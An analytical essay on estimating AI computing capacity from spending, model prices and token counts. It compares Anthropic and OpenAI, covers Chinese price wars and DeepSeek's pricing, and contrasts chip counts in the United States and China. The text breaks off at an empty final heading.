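According to Epoch AI's breakdown of Anthropic's finances, the company had $4.5 billion of revenue in 2025 and spent $4.1 billion on computing for training and $2.7 billion on computing for inference. Epoch AI's *The finances of AI* page puts Anthropic's spending on computing and infrastructure at nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026. The table compares these figures with OpenAI's. Revenue figures for 2026, and OpenAI's for 2025, are run rates, meaning recent revenue extrapolated to a year.

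| Company and period | Revenue | Spending on computing | Revenue per dollar of computing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, 2025 | $4.5 billion | $6.8 billion | $0.66 |
| Anthropic, Q3 2026, annualised | $65 billion | nearly $40 billion | $1.60 |
| OpenAI, 2025 | $13 billion | $16 billion | $0.80 |
| OpenAI, 2026 | over $40 billion | $50 billion (planned) | $0.80 |

Anthropic's revenue grew about 14-fold between these periods while its spending on computing grew about sixfold, so revenue would greatly exaggerate the growth in its capacity. Revenue would also distort a comparison with OpenAI. In the summer of 2026, Anthropic's revenue was about 60% higher than OpenAI's, but its spending on computing was about 20% lower. Part of this difference arises because the two companies book sales through cloud partners differently, which makes Anthropic's revenue look larger relative to OpenAI's.

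Converting spending into a number of chips still requires a price. Epoch AI estimated from OpenAI's electrical capacity that the company had about 400,000 H100-equivalents at the end of 2024 and 1.7 million a year later, so it averaged roughly 1 million during 2025. Its $16 billion bill equals about $15,000 per H100-equivalent per year. Epoch AI also estimated OpenAI's computing capacity from the bill and plausible hourly rents, and got a broadly similar answer.

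Other contracts are far more expensive. In 2026 Anthropic agreed to pay up to $15 billion a year for all of Colossus 1, a data centre in Memphis with about 300,000 H100-equivalents, and part of its larger neighbour. If the whole sum were for Colossus 1, Anthropic would be paying $50,000 a year per H100-equivalent, more than three times what OpenAI paid. The true price is lower because the deal covers additional chips, but Epoch AI thinks Anthropic may be paying a large premium.

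Anthropic's annualised spending of $40 billion would pay for about 2.7 million H100-equivalents at $15,000 each, or 800,000 at $50,000 each. The 800,000 figure is implausible, since Epoch AI thinks Anthropic already had at least 1 million at the end of 2025. An analyst who knows a developer's spending and a few contract prices can therefore estimate its computing capacity to within a factor of about three.

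Such an estimate can still be inaccurate for several reasons. Anthropic's bill in 2025 was just over 40% of OpenAI's, but by the end of the year Anthropic had about 70% of OpenAI's electrical capacity, according to an internal OpenAI memo. Epoch AI suggests that Anthropic's spending may have risen sharply in the final months, in which case the annual bill understates its capacity at the end of the year. A developer's bill also leaves out chips that cloud companies use to serve its models to their own customers. Epoch AI estimates that including those chips would raise OpenAI's total by around 25%, and by 50% at most.

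Computing spending covers training and research as well as inference. Of the $6.8 billion that Anthropic spent on computing in 2025, 60% went to training. Total spending is therefore a poor measure of inference load. It is a better guide to how much inference a company could do if it stopped training, because chips that train models can often run them too.

Companies that own their chips are harder to assess because they pay years in advance. Alphabet's capital spending was $51.4 billion in the third quarter of 2026, up from $24 billion a year earlier (Gerut, 2026, *Alphabet's Google Cloud revenue doubles to $31 billion*). Some of that paid for buildings and equipment that will not be used to run models until later, while chips bought in earlier years were still in use but not counted in the quarter's spending. Adding Alphabet's spending to Anthropic's would also count some chips twice, because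 Anthropic rents TPUs from Google.

Announced plans are an even less direct measure of current capacity. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) notes that Anthropic planned $50 billion of infrastructure in November 2025, when its annualised revenue was under $9 billion. An estimate based on the plan would have overstated the chips Anthropic could use at that point, while one based on revenue would have understated the chips it expected to have.

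## Do price cuts show that capacity is going spare?

Model prices are public and utilisation usually isn't, so an analyst might try to infer idle chips from falling prices. The argument runs:

1. Companies cut prices when their chips stand idle.
2. Prices fell.
3. So chips stood idle.

Spare capacity plausibly leads companies to cut prices. Once a company has paid for a chip, an extra request costs it little more than electricity, so almost any price is better than leaving the chip idle. Hotels discount empty rooms for the same reason.

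A price cut doesn't prove that a company has idle chips, because companies may also cut prices when all their chips are in use. Suppose an analyst thinks a company is as likely as not to have idle chips, and that it would cut its prices with 80% probability if it had them and 60% if it didn't. Seeing a cut should then raise the analyst's estimate of the chance that chips are idle from 50% to just 57%.

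The second premise can also mislead. A company may cut the price of one model while its customers move to a more expensive one. A price cut also attracts new customers, so chips that were idle in April may be fully used by June.

### Other reasons to cut a price

A company may cut its price because it has found a cheaper way to serve the same model. SemiAnalysis' *DeepSeek R1: performance per dollar* puts the cost of a million tokens from R1, served at 38 tokens a second per user, at $1.32 on Nvidia's H100 and $0.16 on its newer B300. A company that switched from the H100 to the B300 could cut its price by 88% and keep the same percentage margin, even with every chip busy. Moving customers to a smaller model has a similar effect.

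Companies also cut prices below cost to take market share from competitors, a practice Fortune (2024) describes as common in China.

Other discounts apply only at quiet times. In February 2025 DeepSeek cut its prices between 00:30 and 08:30 Beijing time, by half for V3 and by three-quarters for R1, according to Pandaily's *DeepSeek Announces Nighttime API Call Price Reduction*. Batch discounts work similarly, because a provider can hold less urgent requests for quiet hours. Doubleword, a company that hosts models, charges half its real-time rate for requests that can wait 24 hours, according to its price list, *DeepSeek V4 Pro 0813*.

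A night discount suggests that chips are free at night, but also that they are busy by day, since the company would otherwise have little reason to shift use to the night. Chips not needed for inference may also be doing other work. DeepSeek's *Day 6*, an account of its own service, reports that the company moved servers from inference to research and training at night. Inference used 278 servers at its peak and 226.75 on average, which left an average of 51 servers, or about 410 chips, for other work.

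### The price war of May 2024

Several of these motives were present in the Chinese price war of May 2024. DeepSeek released its V2 model early that month at 1 yuan per million input tokens and 2 yuan per million output tokens. ByteDance followed with Doubao Pro at 0.8 yuan ($0.11) per million input tokens, which CDO Magazine reported as 99% below the industry average. Wallstreetcn's *Alibaba Cloud triggers a fierce battle* (2024) shows that ByteDance's figure of 99.3% came from comparing Doubao with an Alibaba model that cost 120 yuan, not from a cut in ByteDance's own prices.

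On 21 May, Alibaba cut the input price of Qwen-Long by 97.5%, from 20 yuan to 0.5 yuan per million tokens, which undercut Doubao, according to KrASIA's *LLM prices hit rock bottom in China*. Baidu responded the same day by making two models free, but TechNode's *Price war in China's AI field expanded* (2024) identifies them as the entry-level ERNIE Lite and the faster ERNIE Speed. Baidu still charged 59.90 yuan a month for the best version of its chatbot.

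Doubao was processing 120 billion tokens a day, which would have brought in only 96,000 yuan (about $13,000) a day if ByteDance had charged 0.8 yuan per million tokens for all of them. At the rate DeepSeek achieved in 2025, that load would have needed about 280 chips. Even ten times as many would have been a very small part of China's total.

ByteDance could therefore have afforded to lose money on every token. Its rivals also had a motive to accept losses to win customers. Caixin Global's *Chinese Tech Giants Bet Big on AI to Boost Cloud Business* (2024) reports that growth in the cloud market was slowing and that AI models contributed little to the 12% growth of Baidu's cloud business. The price cuts give almost no information about how busy the country's chips were.

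### Price rises and rationing

DeepSeek ran short of capacity in early 2025, when its models suddenly became famous. For several weeks in February it stopped accepting new payments for API credit, and it introduced the night discount just after it started accepting them again.

Price rises became widespread a year later. In February 2026 Zhipu, a Beijing developer, raised the price of its coding subscriptions by at least 30% and its API fees abroad by 67% to 100%, according to TrendForce (2026). In March Tencent raised the input price of one of its Hunyuan models by 463%, from 0.8 yuan to about 4.5 yuan per million tokens, Securities Times reported. The old price matched the one ByteDance had set for Doubao Pro in the price war.

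Renting chips also became more expensive. *Cloud providers seen pushing up AI service rates* (Cheng, 2026) reports that Alibaba Cloud raised prices for AI computing and storage by up to 34%, citing an explosion in demand and higher supply costs. Baidu announced increases on the same day. People familiar with Alibaba Cloud said it was moving scarce computing capacity towards selling tokens.

ByteDance's prices for new models rose too. Doubao 2.1 Pro, released in June 2026, costs 6 yuan per million input tokens and 30 yuan per million output tokens, according to Zhang Yaqi's *Token calls up more than tenfold*. The input price is 7.5 times that of Doubao Pro in 2024, although the new model is far more capable. ByteDance still marketed it as cheap, and Securities Times puts its overall cost at nearly 80% below that of Anthropic's leading models.

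Few customers pay the uncached input price of 6 yuan per million for most of their tokens, because cached input costs only 1.2 yuan. ByteDance says the combined price for coding and agent work is 1.96 yuan per million. If that average uses the three list prices, at least 84% of the tokens are cached input and at most 2.6% are output. Multiplying all of Doubao's tokens by the 6 yuan price would overstate what customers pay for coding and agent work about threefold.

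Other companies were cutting prices in the same months. eWeek's *DeepSeek V4 Pushes China's AI Rivals to Slash Prices* mentions a 99% cut by Xiaomi, better known for its phones, and a warning that it may be hard to sustain. DeepSeek's own prices fell and then rose again within four months. These are its output prices for V4-Pro, its most capable model, per million tokens:

| Date in 2026 | Peak hours | Other hours |
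|---|---|---|
| Launch in April | 24 yuan (about $3.48) | Same |
| Permanent cut in May | 6 yuan ($0.87) | Same |
| Plan announced by July | 12 yuan | 6 yuan |
| From 16 August | $3.96 | $1.98 |

The "permanent" cut lasted less than three months, and the peak price ended up above the launch price.

### Could very low prices cover the cost of chips?

DeepSeek's *Day 6* also gives an estimate of costs. It assumes that an H800 costs $2 an hour to rent, so the servers that ran V3 and R1 for 24 hours in February 2025 cost $87,072. If DeepSeek had billed every token at R1's prices, it would have earned $562,027:

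$$\frac{562{,}027 - 87{,}072}{87{,}072} \approx 545\%$$

This figure is a markup on cost, although DeepSeek called it a profit margin. As a share of revenue, the profit would be 85%. DeepSeek could have charged a sixth of R1's prices for every token and still covered the cost of the chips.

DeepSeek's reported server speeds imply a chip cost of about $0.30 per million output tokens, while R1's price was $2.19. They also imply a chip cost of about $0.14 per million uncached input tokens, or about $0.06 per million input tokens when cached ones are included. LMSYS calculated a cost of $0.20 per million output tokens in its own test on H100s, about a fifth of what DeepSeek charged for its chat model. At $2 per chip per hour, that figure covers only the chips doing decode, so it seems to leave out the cost of processing the input.

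These costs suggest that some prices in the 2024 price war were less extreme than they looked. Doubao Pro's $0.11 and Qwen-Long's $0.07 per million input tokens fall between DeepSeek's average cost and its cost for uncached input. With 2024 software, a company serving a model as large as V3 would probably have lost money at those prices, but one serving a smaller model might not have.

DeepSeek said its actual revenue was substantially lower than the theoretical figure, because V3 was priced below R1, users of the website and app paid nothing, and some paid use was discounted at night. It did not publish what share of tokens customers paid for. If about one token in six had earned R1's full price, with the same mix of input and output, revenue would have covered the rent.

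The calculation also leaves out training, research and staff, which can cost much more than serving customers. Gordon reports that Zhipu lost 4.7 billion yuan in 2025 on revenue of 724 million yuan, mainly because of research and development. A developer can therefore lose heavily overall without selling its tokens below the cost of chips.

DeepSeek counted only the cost of the servers it was using for inference at each moment, because it had other work for the rest at night. Counting all 278 servers around the clock would have raised the cost to $106,752 and lowered the markup to 426%. The $2 rent is an assumption too, but at $4 the original markup would still be 223%. With margins this wide, a company like DeepSeek could cut prices sharply even if it had no idle chips.

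### How much of a cut can falling costs explain?

Epoch AI's David Roodman estimates in *The plunging price of thought* (2026) that the cost of reaching a given score on benchmarks of maths, science and games of skill has fallen by about 47% a quarter since 2023, or 13-fold a year. For instance, *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (Roodman and Bye, 2026) compares two OpenAI models that scored 75% on a test of PhD-level science. The first cost 30 cents a question in January 2025. Less than 18 months later, the second cost 0.04 cents a question.

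Roodman's method takes the cheapest model that reaches the score at each date, so the trend includes switching to smaller models. It also uses the prices that customers pay, which already reflect any subsidy, so using the trend to rule out subsidy would be circular. The trend also does not measure the average price of AI, as TechSpot's *The cost of AI performance is falling so fast* (2026) points out.

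*The Price of Progress* (2025) finds that the price of a given level of performance falls 5- to 10-fold a year. It tries to isolate the technical gains by comparing only open models, which reduces the effect of changing profit margins, and by removing the fall in hardware prices. It attributes the remaining fall, about threefold a year, to better algorithms.

The table shows how long each trend would take to produce three of the price cuts.

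| Price cut | Size | At 13-fold a year | At 3-fold a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba's Qwen-Long, 2024 | 40-fold | 17 months | 40 months |
| DeepSeek's V4-Pro, 2026 | 4-fold | 6 to 7 months | 15 months |
| Xiaomi, 2026 | 100-fold | 22 months | 50 months |

Alibaba had launched its first Qwen model only 13 months before its cut, so even the faster trend is too slow to explain the whole cut. DeepSeek cut V4-Pro's price from 24 yuan to 6 yuan about a month after launch. A month of progress at Epoch AI's rate would have lowered it only to 19 yuan. Progress can be uneven, and software for a new model often improves quickly, but most of a sudden cut usually has another cause.

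### A test for telling the explanations apart

An analyst can look for other evidence that would differ between the explanations:

| Evidence | Idle chips | Selling below cost | Cheaper serving or smaller models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip rental prices | Fall | Hold steady or rise | May move either way |
| Waiting times and usage limits | Waits are short and limits loosen | Waits grow or limits tighten as customers arrive | Waits and limits ease, at least at first |
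| Off-peak and batch discounts | Small, because chips are free at all hours | Remain if days are busy | Remain if days are busy |
| New chip orders | Slow down | Continue | Continue |
| Statements of shortage | Unlikely | Plausible | Plausible |

If a discount applies only at night or to batches, and daytime prices hold, the likely explanation is a daily lull.

To tell whether a price cut reflects a subsidy or cheaper serving, the analyst also needs to estimate serving costs. These are easiest to estimate for open models, because independent companies can run the models and publish their speeds. If several of these companies can match the developer's price and stay in business, the developer is probably not selling below cost.

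Each kind of evidence has weaknesses. Chip rents rise when memory becomes expensive, even if demand is flat. They may also rise when a company takes chips off the rental market to sell tokens instead, as Alibaba seems to have done, and the same move could push token prices down. Companies order chips long before delivery, so orders reflect old expectations. Companies also have an incentive to report shortages, because a shortage makes them look good to investors.

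The evidence counts against the idea that DeepSeek cut its price in May 2026 because it had idle chips. Chinese cloud companies had just raised their prices for AI computing. When DeepSeek launched V4-Pro in April, it blamed the high price on "constraints in high-end compute capacity", according to Geo News (2026). Within weeks of the cut, it was planning to charge double in busy hours.

New chips may explain the cut. DeepSeek had said that it expected the price to fall sharply once Huawei's Ascend 950 systems arrived, but it did not disclose whether extra chips were the reason for the cut. If they were, its capacity had grown, which doesn't mean that it had idle chips. DeepSeek may also have set the launch price high to limit demand. The August price increase suggests that 6 yuan was too low for the capacity DeepSeek had, so the cut was probably at least partly an attempt to win customers.

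A shortage of capacity explains part of DeepSeek's price rise in August 2026. Rai (2026), in *DeepSeek increases prices for AI services by multiple times*, reports that DeepSeek wanted "to allocate resources more reasonably" and to move work to less congested periods. DeepSeek limits V4-Pro to 500 simultaneous requests, compared with 2,500 for the smaller V4-Flash (*Models & Pricing*). APIYI (2026), which resells access, said it was paying more for backup routes to cover DeepSeek's capacity shortfalls, although it had its own price rise to justify.

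Congestion in busy hours can explain only part of the increase, however. The peak output price rose 4.6-fold, from $0.87 to $3.96. The difference between peak and off-peak rates accounts for a factor of two, and the remaining factor of 2.3 applies at all hours. Customers therefore also pay more than twice as much as before in off-peak hours, which make up 133 of the 168 hours in a week.

DeepSeek may have been short of chips around the clock, but it had other reasons to charge more. It had just released an improved version of the model, and Rai reports that it was raising money and preparing to sell shares to the public. Its costs were not obviously rising when it raised the price, because serving had become more efficient. The Next Web's *DeepSeek breaks China's AI price war with peak-hour surge pricing* (2026) describes a new speculative-decoding system that DeepSeek said could speed up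 responses by as much as 85%.

**Google's statements of shortage in 2026.** Pichai told investors in July that Google was still short of supply. He had an interest in saying so, because a shortage makes heavy capital spending easier to defend. But he also said that existing cloud customers were exceeding their spending commitments by more than 50%, and other evidence fits his account.

The Next Web reported at the start of that month that chip rents were climbing and that Amazon had raised its prices. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* reports that the computing power of the Google TPUs shipped by Broadcom, Google's chip partner, doubled from the second quarter to the third, to 2 million H100-equivalents. Google would be unlikely to take deliveries on that scale if it had many idle chips, although some of the TPUs go to its customers. Google's prices don't suggest a surplus either. The investor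 Tunguz calculates in *AI Model Inflation* that they roughly triple each year as new models replace old ones.

Pichai said in the same remarks that AI Mode's responses cost less than at any time since its launch, and Google had released two inexpensive models the day before. Both are consistent with a company trying to serve more requests with too few chips, though an analyst who looked only at costs and product launches could easily have concluded that Google had spare capacity. Google published no waiting times that would settle the matter.

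## Does the country that reports more tokens have more capacity?

In February 2026 the state broadcaster CGTN reported that Chinese models had passed American ones worldwide. The report, *Chinese AI models overtake U.S. rivals in global token usage* (2026), relied on data from OpenRouter, a marketplace that gives developers access to hundreds of companies' models through one account. In April Yang cited OpenRouter's ranking alongside China's official total of 140 trillion tokens a day and concluded that China had overtaken the United States in AI use. The Global Times article *Led by DeepSeek, Chinese AI models take top five positions* (Chu, 2026) described the token as a key measure of both AI usage and computing consumption.

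### What OpenRouter measures

OpenRouter forwards each request to a company that hosts the chosen model, and it counts the tokens. Journalists then group the models by the nationality of their developers. In the week to 22 November 2026, Chinese models processed 111 trillion tokens and American models 19 trillion, out of 210 trillion on the platform, according to Yicai Global's *Chinese LLMs Rank First in Call Volume on OpenRouter* (2026). One DeepSeek model, V4.1-Flash-1017, processed 65 trillion.

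The two national figures add up to only 130 trillion, apparently because they cover just the nine most-used models. Nobody has assigned the other 80 trillion tokens to a country. Chinese models would have led in November even if all of those tokens had gone to American ones, but the lead was less certain in the spring. Of the 27 trillion tokens in the week to 5 April, Yang attributes 13 trillion to Chinese models and 3 trillion to American ones. If these figures also covered only the top models, the remaining 11 trillion could have put American models ahead.

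Chinese models didn't lead continuously either. Yang counted five straight weeks in the lead by 5 April, but the 30-week run that Yicai Global reported in November began in the week to 3 May, so Chinese models must have fallen behind at least once in between.

OpenRouter's traffic is small compared with the national totals. Its 210 trillion tokens a week equal 30 trillion a day, or 6% of the 500 trillion a day that China reported for June. Yicai Global notes that OpenRouter's data exclude developers' own APIs, cloud platforms, private systems and consumer apps. The ranking therefore leaves out ChatGPT, Google's search summaries and the Doubao app.

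Much of the demand for Chinese models on OpenRouter also comes from Americans. A personal blog post, *China's AI Models Just Overtook the US in Usage*, reports that 47% of the platform's users are in the United States and 6% in China. Yang quotes OpenRouter's chief operating officer as saying that American companies use Chinese models disproportionately in their agents.

A ranking by spending would look quite different. Fortune (2026) cites an analysis in which Anthropic had about 12% of OpenRouter's tokens but roughly half of the spending. Customers therefore paid about seven times as much per token for Anthropic's models as for the others. Part of that difference may be profit, but a token from a large model usually takes more computation than one from the small "Flash" models at the top of the token ranking.

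In 2025, DeepSeek achieved a rate of 428 million tokens per chip per day. At that rate, the Chinese models' traffic in that November week would have needed about 37,000 H800s, equal to about 2% of the computing power in China. Many of the chips that handled the traffic were probably outside China.

### The missing American total

The US government publishes no national token count. The company figures from earlier sections add up to about 115 trillion a day: 105 trillion for Google in May 2026, 8.6 trillion for OpenAI's API in October 2025, and 1.4 trillion for Microsoft's Foundry in the year to June 2025. This sum leaves out ChatGPT, Anthropic and Meta, and the OpenAI and Microsoft figures are old.

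The reported totals also omit use inside companies. Epoch AI reported in May 2026 that Meta's 85,000 employees had used 60 trillion tokens in a month. That is 2 trillion a day, more than Microsoft had reported for all of Foundry's customers.

Epoch AI also cites an estimate by the newsletter Exponential View that all providers worldwide process 40 quadrillion tokens a quarter, or about 440 trillion a day. Subtracting Liu Liehong's figure of 140 trillion for China leaves 300 trillion for everyone else. American companies probably process most of this, which would put them ahead of China by about two to one.

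The 500 trillion figure for June gives the opposite impression, since it is larger than the estimate for the whole world. But the world estimate is from an earlier date, and Epoch AI says world use was growing about tenfold a year, so the world total could have doubled by June. China would then have had about half of it. Which country appears to process more tokens therefore depends on which Chinese series an analyst chooses.

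### Whose token is it?

A complete American total would still need a rule for deciding which tokens are American. These examples show how the developer, the user and the chips can be in different countries:

| Example | Developer | User | Chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| An American start-up runs a DeepSeek model through an American host | China | United States | Probably United States |
| A German reads a Google search summary | United States | Germany | Not disclosed |
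| A company in Shanghai uses an Alibaba model on servers rented in Malaysia | China | China | Malaysia |
| A Brazilian developer buys tokens from a Chinese company's own service in China | China | Brazil | China |

The first example is common because anyone can download an open-weight model and run it. Bresnick (2026), in *Data centers full of U.S. chips are serving Chinese AI models*, reports that at least 16 hosting companies based outside China, including Amazon, offer DeepSeek's latest model. American hosts such as Together AI, Baseten and Fireworks also serve Chinese models on American-designed chips. When OpenRouter sends a request to one of these hosts, its tokens count toward China in the ranking, but the request uses American capacity.

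Google's total has the opposite problem because it covers users all over the world, and Google doesn't break it down by where the users or data centres are. Counting all 105 trillion tokens as American makes sense for estimating what American companies can run, but it overstates the load on chips inside the United States.

Data centres in China use Chinese capacity when they serve foreign customers. In ChinaTalk, Nick Corvino includes DeepSeek's large international user base in his estimate of the load on Chinese hardware. An analyst estimating China's chips should therefore count tokens served to foreigners, though they would subtract them to measure how much AI Chinese people use. The tokens from ByteDance's overseas sales of Seedance also count if ByteDance serves them from China.

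Chinese companies also run models on chips abroad. The largest uncertainty in ChinaTalk's estimate of rented computing comes from a ByteDance cluster built with Oracle in Johor, Malaysia.

*What's going on with Jensen Huang, Megaspeed, and export controls?* (Grunewald, 2026) describes a dispute over which country Megaspeed's chips are in. Megaspeed, a nominally Singaporean company, imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips between 2023 and November 2025 and rented servers in Southeast Asia to Alibaba and other Chinese companies. In an audit in late 2025, Nvidia found about 86,000 of the chips but could not find the other 50,000. Nvidia later said it had identified "substantially" all of them, and Megaspeed denies smuggling any. Token counts couldn't show where the chips are, because Alibaba's models would process the same tokens on a chip in Johor as on one in Shanghai.

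The US government first used its authority to restrict such rentals in a rule that took effect on 19 November 2026. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), the rule requires a licence for advanced chips in data centres that provide "significant" computing to companies with headquarters in China. Exporters also need licences to send such chips to Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia, Thailand and Brazil, with an exception for American-owned customers.

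The Commerce Department's export control bureau, BIS (2026), said the rule was meant to stop companies from using remote access to get around restrictions on shipments. If the rule works, Chinese companies will have less computing power abroad. But American hosts can still serve Chinese models to other customers, so China's lead on OpenRouter could continue.

### Counting the chips

Estimates of physical capacity all put the United States far ahead. Of the AI computing power sold since 2022, 72% is located in the United States and about 10% in China. Five American companies owned 71% of AI computing power at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024 according to Epoch AI, while Chinese companies owned just over 5%.

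China's share looks larger when measured in electrical power. Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast*, using Epoch AI's ownership data, puts that share at about 11% of the world total. If the two ownership shares refer to similar dates, Chinese companies' chips do about half as much computing per watt as everyone else's. Power is therefore a poor substitute for a chip count when one country has older or less efficient hardware.

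Individual sites and companies show a similar gap. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei's large data centre in Horinger, Inner Mongolia, has 7% of the computing capacity of Colossus 2, the largest site in the United States. Understanding AI's *A big lesson of my China visit* mentions an estimate that OpenAI has about as much computing capacity as the entire Chinese AI industry. That estimate fits Epoch AI's figure of 1.7 million H100-equivalents for OpenAI.

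Aqib Zakaria's count for ChinaTalk gives the most detailed picture of what China has:

| Source of computing | H100-equivalents | 90% range |
|---|---|---|
| Foreign chips bought legally | 460,000 | 395,000 to 570,000 |
| Smuggled chips | 452,000 | 194,000 to 1.3 million |
| Chips made by Chinese companies | 904,000 | 560,000 to 1.1 million |
| Chips rented abroad | 1.03 million | 600,000 to 1.8 million |
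| Total | 2.8 million | 1.8 million to 4.8 million |

Zakaria's figures for purchases and domestic production come largely from company disclosures and Epoch AI's data. The other two rows come from simulations, and news reports can change them a lot. When prosecutors charged executives of the server maker Supermicro over a plot to sell $2.6 billion of Nvidia chips to China, his median estimate for smuggling in 2025 rose from 240,000 to 312,000 H100-equivalents.

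Other estimates of smuggling are not all independent. *Should We Track AI Chips?* (Tavenner, 2026) cites a figure of over 450,000 chips for 2024 and 2025, so close to Zakaria's that it may be the same estimate. Zakaria took his number for 2024 from CNAS (2025), a think tank that had extrapolated from known cases. CNAS estimated that smuggled chips made up between 1% and 30% of the inference capacity China acquired in 2024. Epoch AI's median of 660,000 chips through 2025 is higher, but within Zakaria's range.

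Trade records offer a partial check. Juniewicz's *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia* found that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China. Electricity requirements can also reveal a suspicious order. Grunewald notes that the servers a Bangkok company reportedly received would have needed over 100 megawatts, while Thailand has only a few hundred megawatts of data centre capacity.

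Rented chips could change China's total more than smuggled ones. *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?* (King, 2026) estimates that Chinese companies rent between 670,000 and 9 million H100-equivalents. The upper bound assumes that they rent everything on the world rental market that the leading American developers don't use. King thinks the true figure is probably near the lower bound.

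**China's official figure.** China's government reports computing capacity as well as tokens. CGTN (2026) gives a total of 1.88 million petaflops for AI at the end of March 2026, measured in 16-bit arithmetic. One petaflop is a quadrillion operations a second, and an H100 performs about 0.99 petaflops at that precision:

$$\frac{1{,}880{,}000}{0.99} \approx 1.9 \text{ million H100-equivalents}$$

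This is very close to the 1.8 million that Zakaria counted inside China. The agreement may be partly luck, because the official figure dates from a few months later and may not include smuggled chips.

The same official figure corresponds to roughly the number of chips that outside analysts had already found, though it led to claims about a secret stockpile. The Star's *China's dark compute power could be 6,000 times higher than current estimates* (2026) compares the figure with the computing power of the Chinese machines on the Top500 list of supercomputers. That list is voluntary, and most AI clusters never appear on it. It also ranks machines by 64-bit arithmetic, at which an H100 is about 15 times slower than at 16-bit.

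The National Data Bureau, which publishes China's token total, ranks the country second in the world in AI computing power, according to CCPIT's *China ranks second globally in intelligent computing power* (2026).

Some chips appear in national counts before anyone can use them. *WHERE ARE THE CHIPS NOW?* (Crawford, 2026) cites a Reuters report that about 600,000 Nvidia H200s were in Hong Kong, waiting for permission to enter mainland China. An H200 has the same arithmetic speed as an H100, so this stockpile equals a third of Zakaria's count for chips inside China. American export rules treat Hong Kong as part of China, but chips stored there add nothing to inference capacity. Grunewald estimates that only about 40,000 H200s had entered the mainland under the licences available since December 2025.

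Epoch AI acknowledges that H100-equivalents suit training better than inference, so using them here could understate China's position. Zakaria counts China's 1.5 million H20s as only 224,000 H100-equivalents because they do arithmetic slowly. If each H20 could serve models as well as one H100, the total inside China would rise from 1.8 million to 3.1 million H100-equivalents. But a similar correction would help the United States more. The GB300 counts as 2.5 H100-equivalents but scores about 25 times as high as an H100 for agent work, and American companies can buy it freely.

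Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, has argued that China could make up for weaker chips by using four or ten times as many (ChinaTalk, *No Jensen, Not All Compute is Created Equal*). This is more plausible for inference than for training, because different users' requests can run on separate servers. But China's total in H100-equivalents already includes its weaker chips, and it is still far smaller than the US total.

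### The rankings disagree

Zakaria cites Epoch AI's estimate that the leading chip designers had sold 20 million H100-equivalents in total. If 72% of them are in the United States, the country has about 14.4 million. The table compares this with the 1.8 million in China and with the tokens each country or its companies have reported.

| | United States | China | Leader |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reported tokens a day | 115 trillion (three companies) | 500 trillion | China, 4.3 times |
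| H800s needed at DeepSeek's rate | 270,000 | 1.2 million | China, 4.3 times |
| Installed H100-equivalents | 14.4 million | 1.8 million | United States, 8 times |
| Reported tokens per installed H100-equivalent a day | 8 million | 280 million | China, 35 times |

Most of the chip counts are from around the end of 2025 and the Chinese token figure is from June 2026, so the last row overstates tokens per chip in both countries. Correcting for that would not remove a 35-fold difference.

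Undeclared hardware can't explain China's higher number of tokens per chip either. China would need 63 million H100-equivalents to have as few tokens per chip as the United States, three times as many as the leading designers had sold worldwide. A more realistic high estimate is 5.1 million, about a third of the American stock. It adds Epoch AI's upper bound of 1.6 million for smuggled chips to the top of Zakaria's ranges for purchased, domestic and rented ones.

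Only King's upper bound for rentals would reverse the ranking, and only if chips are counted by which country's companies use them, since the United States would still own the rented chips.

### What could reconcile them?

More ordinary explanations can account for the whole difference. The table changes one assumption at a time and keeps each earlier change.

| Assumption | Chinese tokens per chip, relative to American |
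|---|---|
| Figures as reported | 35 times |
| China processes 140 trillion tokens a day, not 500 trillion | 9.7 times |
| American companies process 300 trillion, not 115 trillion | 3.7 times |
| The average Chinese token needs half as much computing | 1.9 times |
| China devotes twice as large a share of its chips' time to inference | 0.9 times |

Changing to the wider count of 140 trillion tokens has the largest effect. The two Chinese totals probably come from different agencies with different definitions, so what CAICT counts may explain much of the apparent lead in tokens per chip.

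The larger total of 500 trillion tokens a day is hard to reconcile with Corvino's assumption, in his work for ChinaTalk, that 20% of China's chips are active at a given time. If 20% of the 1.8 million chips in China ran at DeepSeek's rate, they would process 154 trillion tokens a day, slightly more than Liu's figure. Processing 500 trillion would take 65% of the chips.

The 300 trillion figure comes from Exponential View's world estimate and is uncertain, but the three-company sum certainly understates American use. Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI alone could process 10 to 100 trillion tokens a day with its hardware in 2025, most of which would not have appeared in its API count.

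**Smaller models.** According to an analysis by the Financial Times' Chinese edition, relayed in ChinesePress.com's *Top for 15 weeks in a row* (2026), leading Chinese models use up to about 10% of their parameters for each token and American ones use 15% to 30%. The leading American developers keep their designs secret, so the American range must be partly guesswork. Computing per token also depends on the number of active parameters, not their share of the total. The Flash models that dominate OpenRouter may differ from the largest American models in computing per token by much more than the roughly twofold gap between these shares.

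Corvino's conversion rate suggests a larger difference. He converted the token use of OpenAI's business customers into chips at 0.8 million tokens per H100-equivalent per hour, or 19 million a day. DeepSeek's rate was 22 times higher. At Corvino's rate, 500 trillion tokens a day would need 26 million H100-equivalents, more than the world total that Zakaria cites.

The match between Corvino's and Zakaria's estimates doesn't show that reported tokens lead to the right number of chips. They separately arrived at 2.8 million H100-equivalents, but Corvino built his estimate from guesses about users and businesses, without the official token total. The same conversion, at his rate, turns his inference load of 237,000 H100-equivalents into only 4.5 trillion tokens a day, about 3% of Liu's figure.

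Processing more video would help explain China's high number of tokens per chip only if a video token took less computing than a text token, and Volcano Engine's prices don't suggest that it does.

Chinese companies probably keep their chips busier than American companies do. Understanding AI reports that computing shortages are holding Chinese companies back, and a company short of chips has less reason to leave any idle. American companies also use much of their computing power for work that produces no reported tokens. Training took 60% of Anthropic's computing budget in 2025. Epoch AI estimates that Google and Meta together own about a third of the world's AI computing power, and both use AI chips to choose advertisements and recommend content as well as to run language models.

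Chinese companies do all of these things too, so the factor of two in the table is a guess. But the calculation doesn't depend on any single value. For example, if the average Chinese token needed a quarter as much computing, China could devote the same share of chip time to inference as the United States and the numbers would still roughly match.

### What token counts can add

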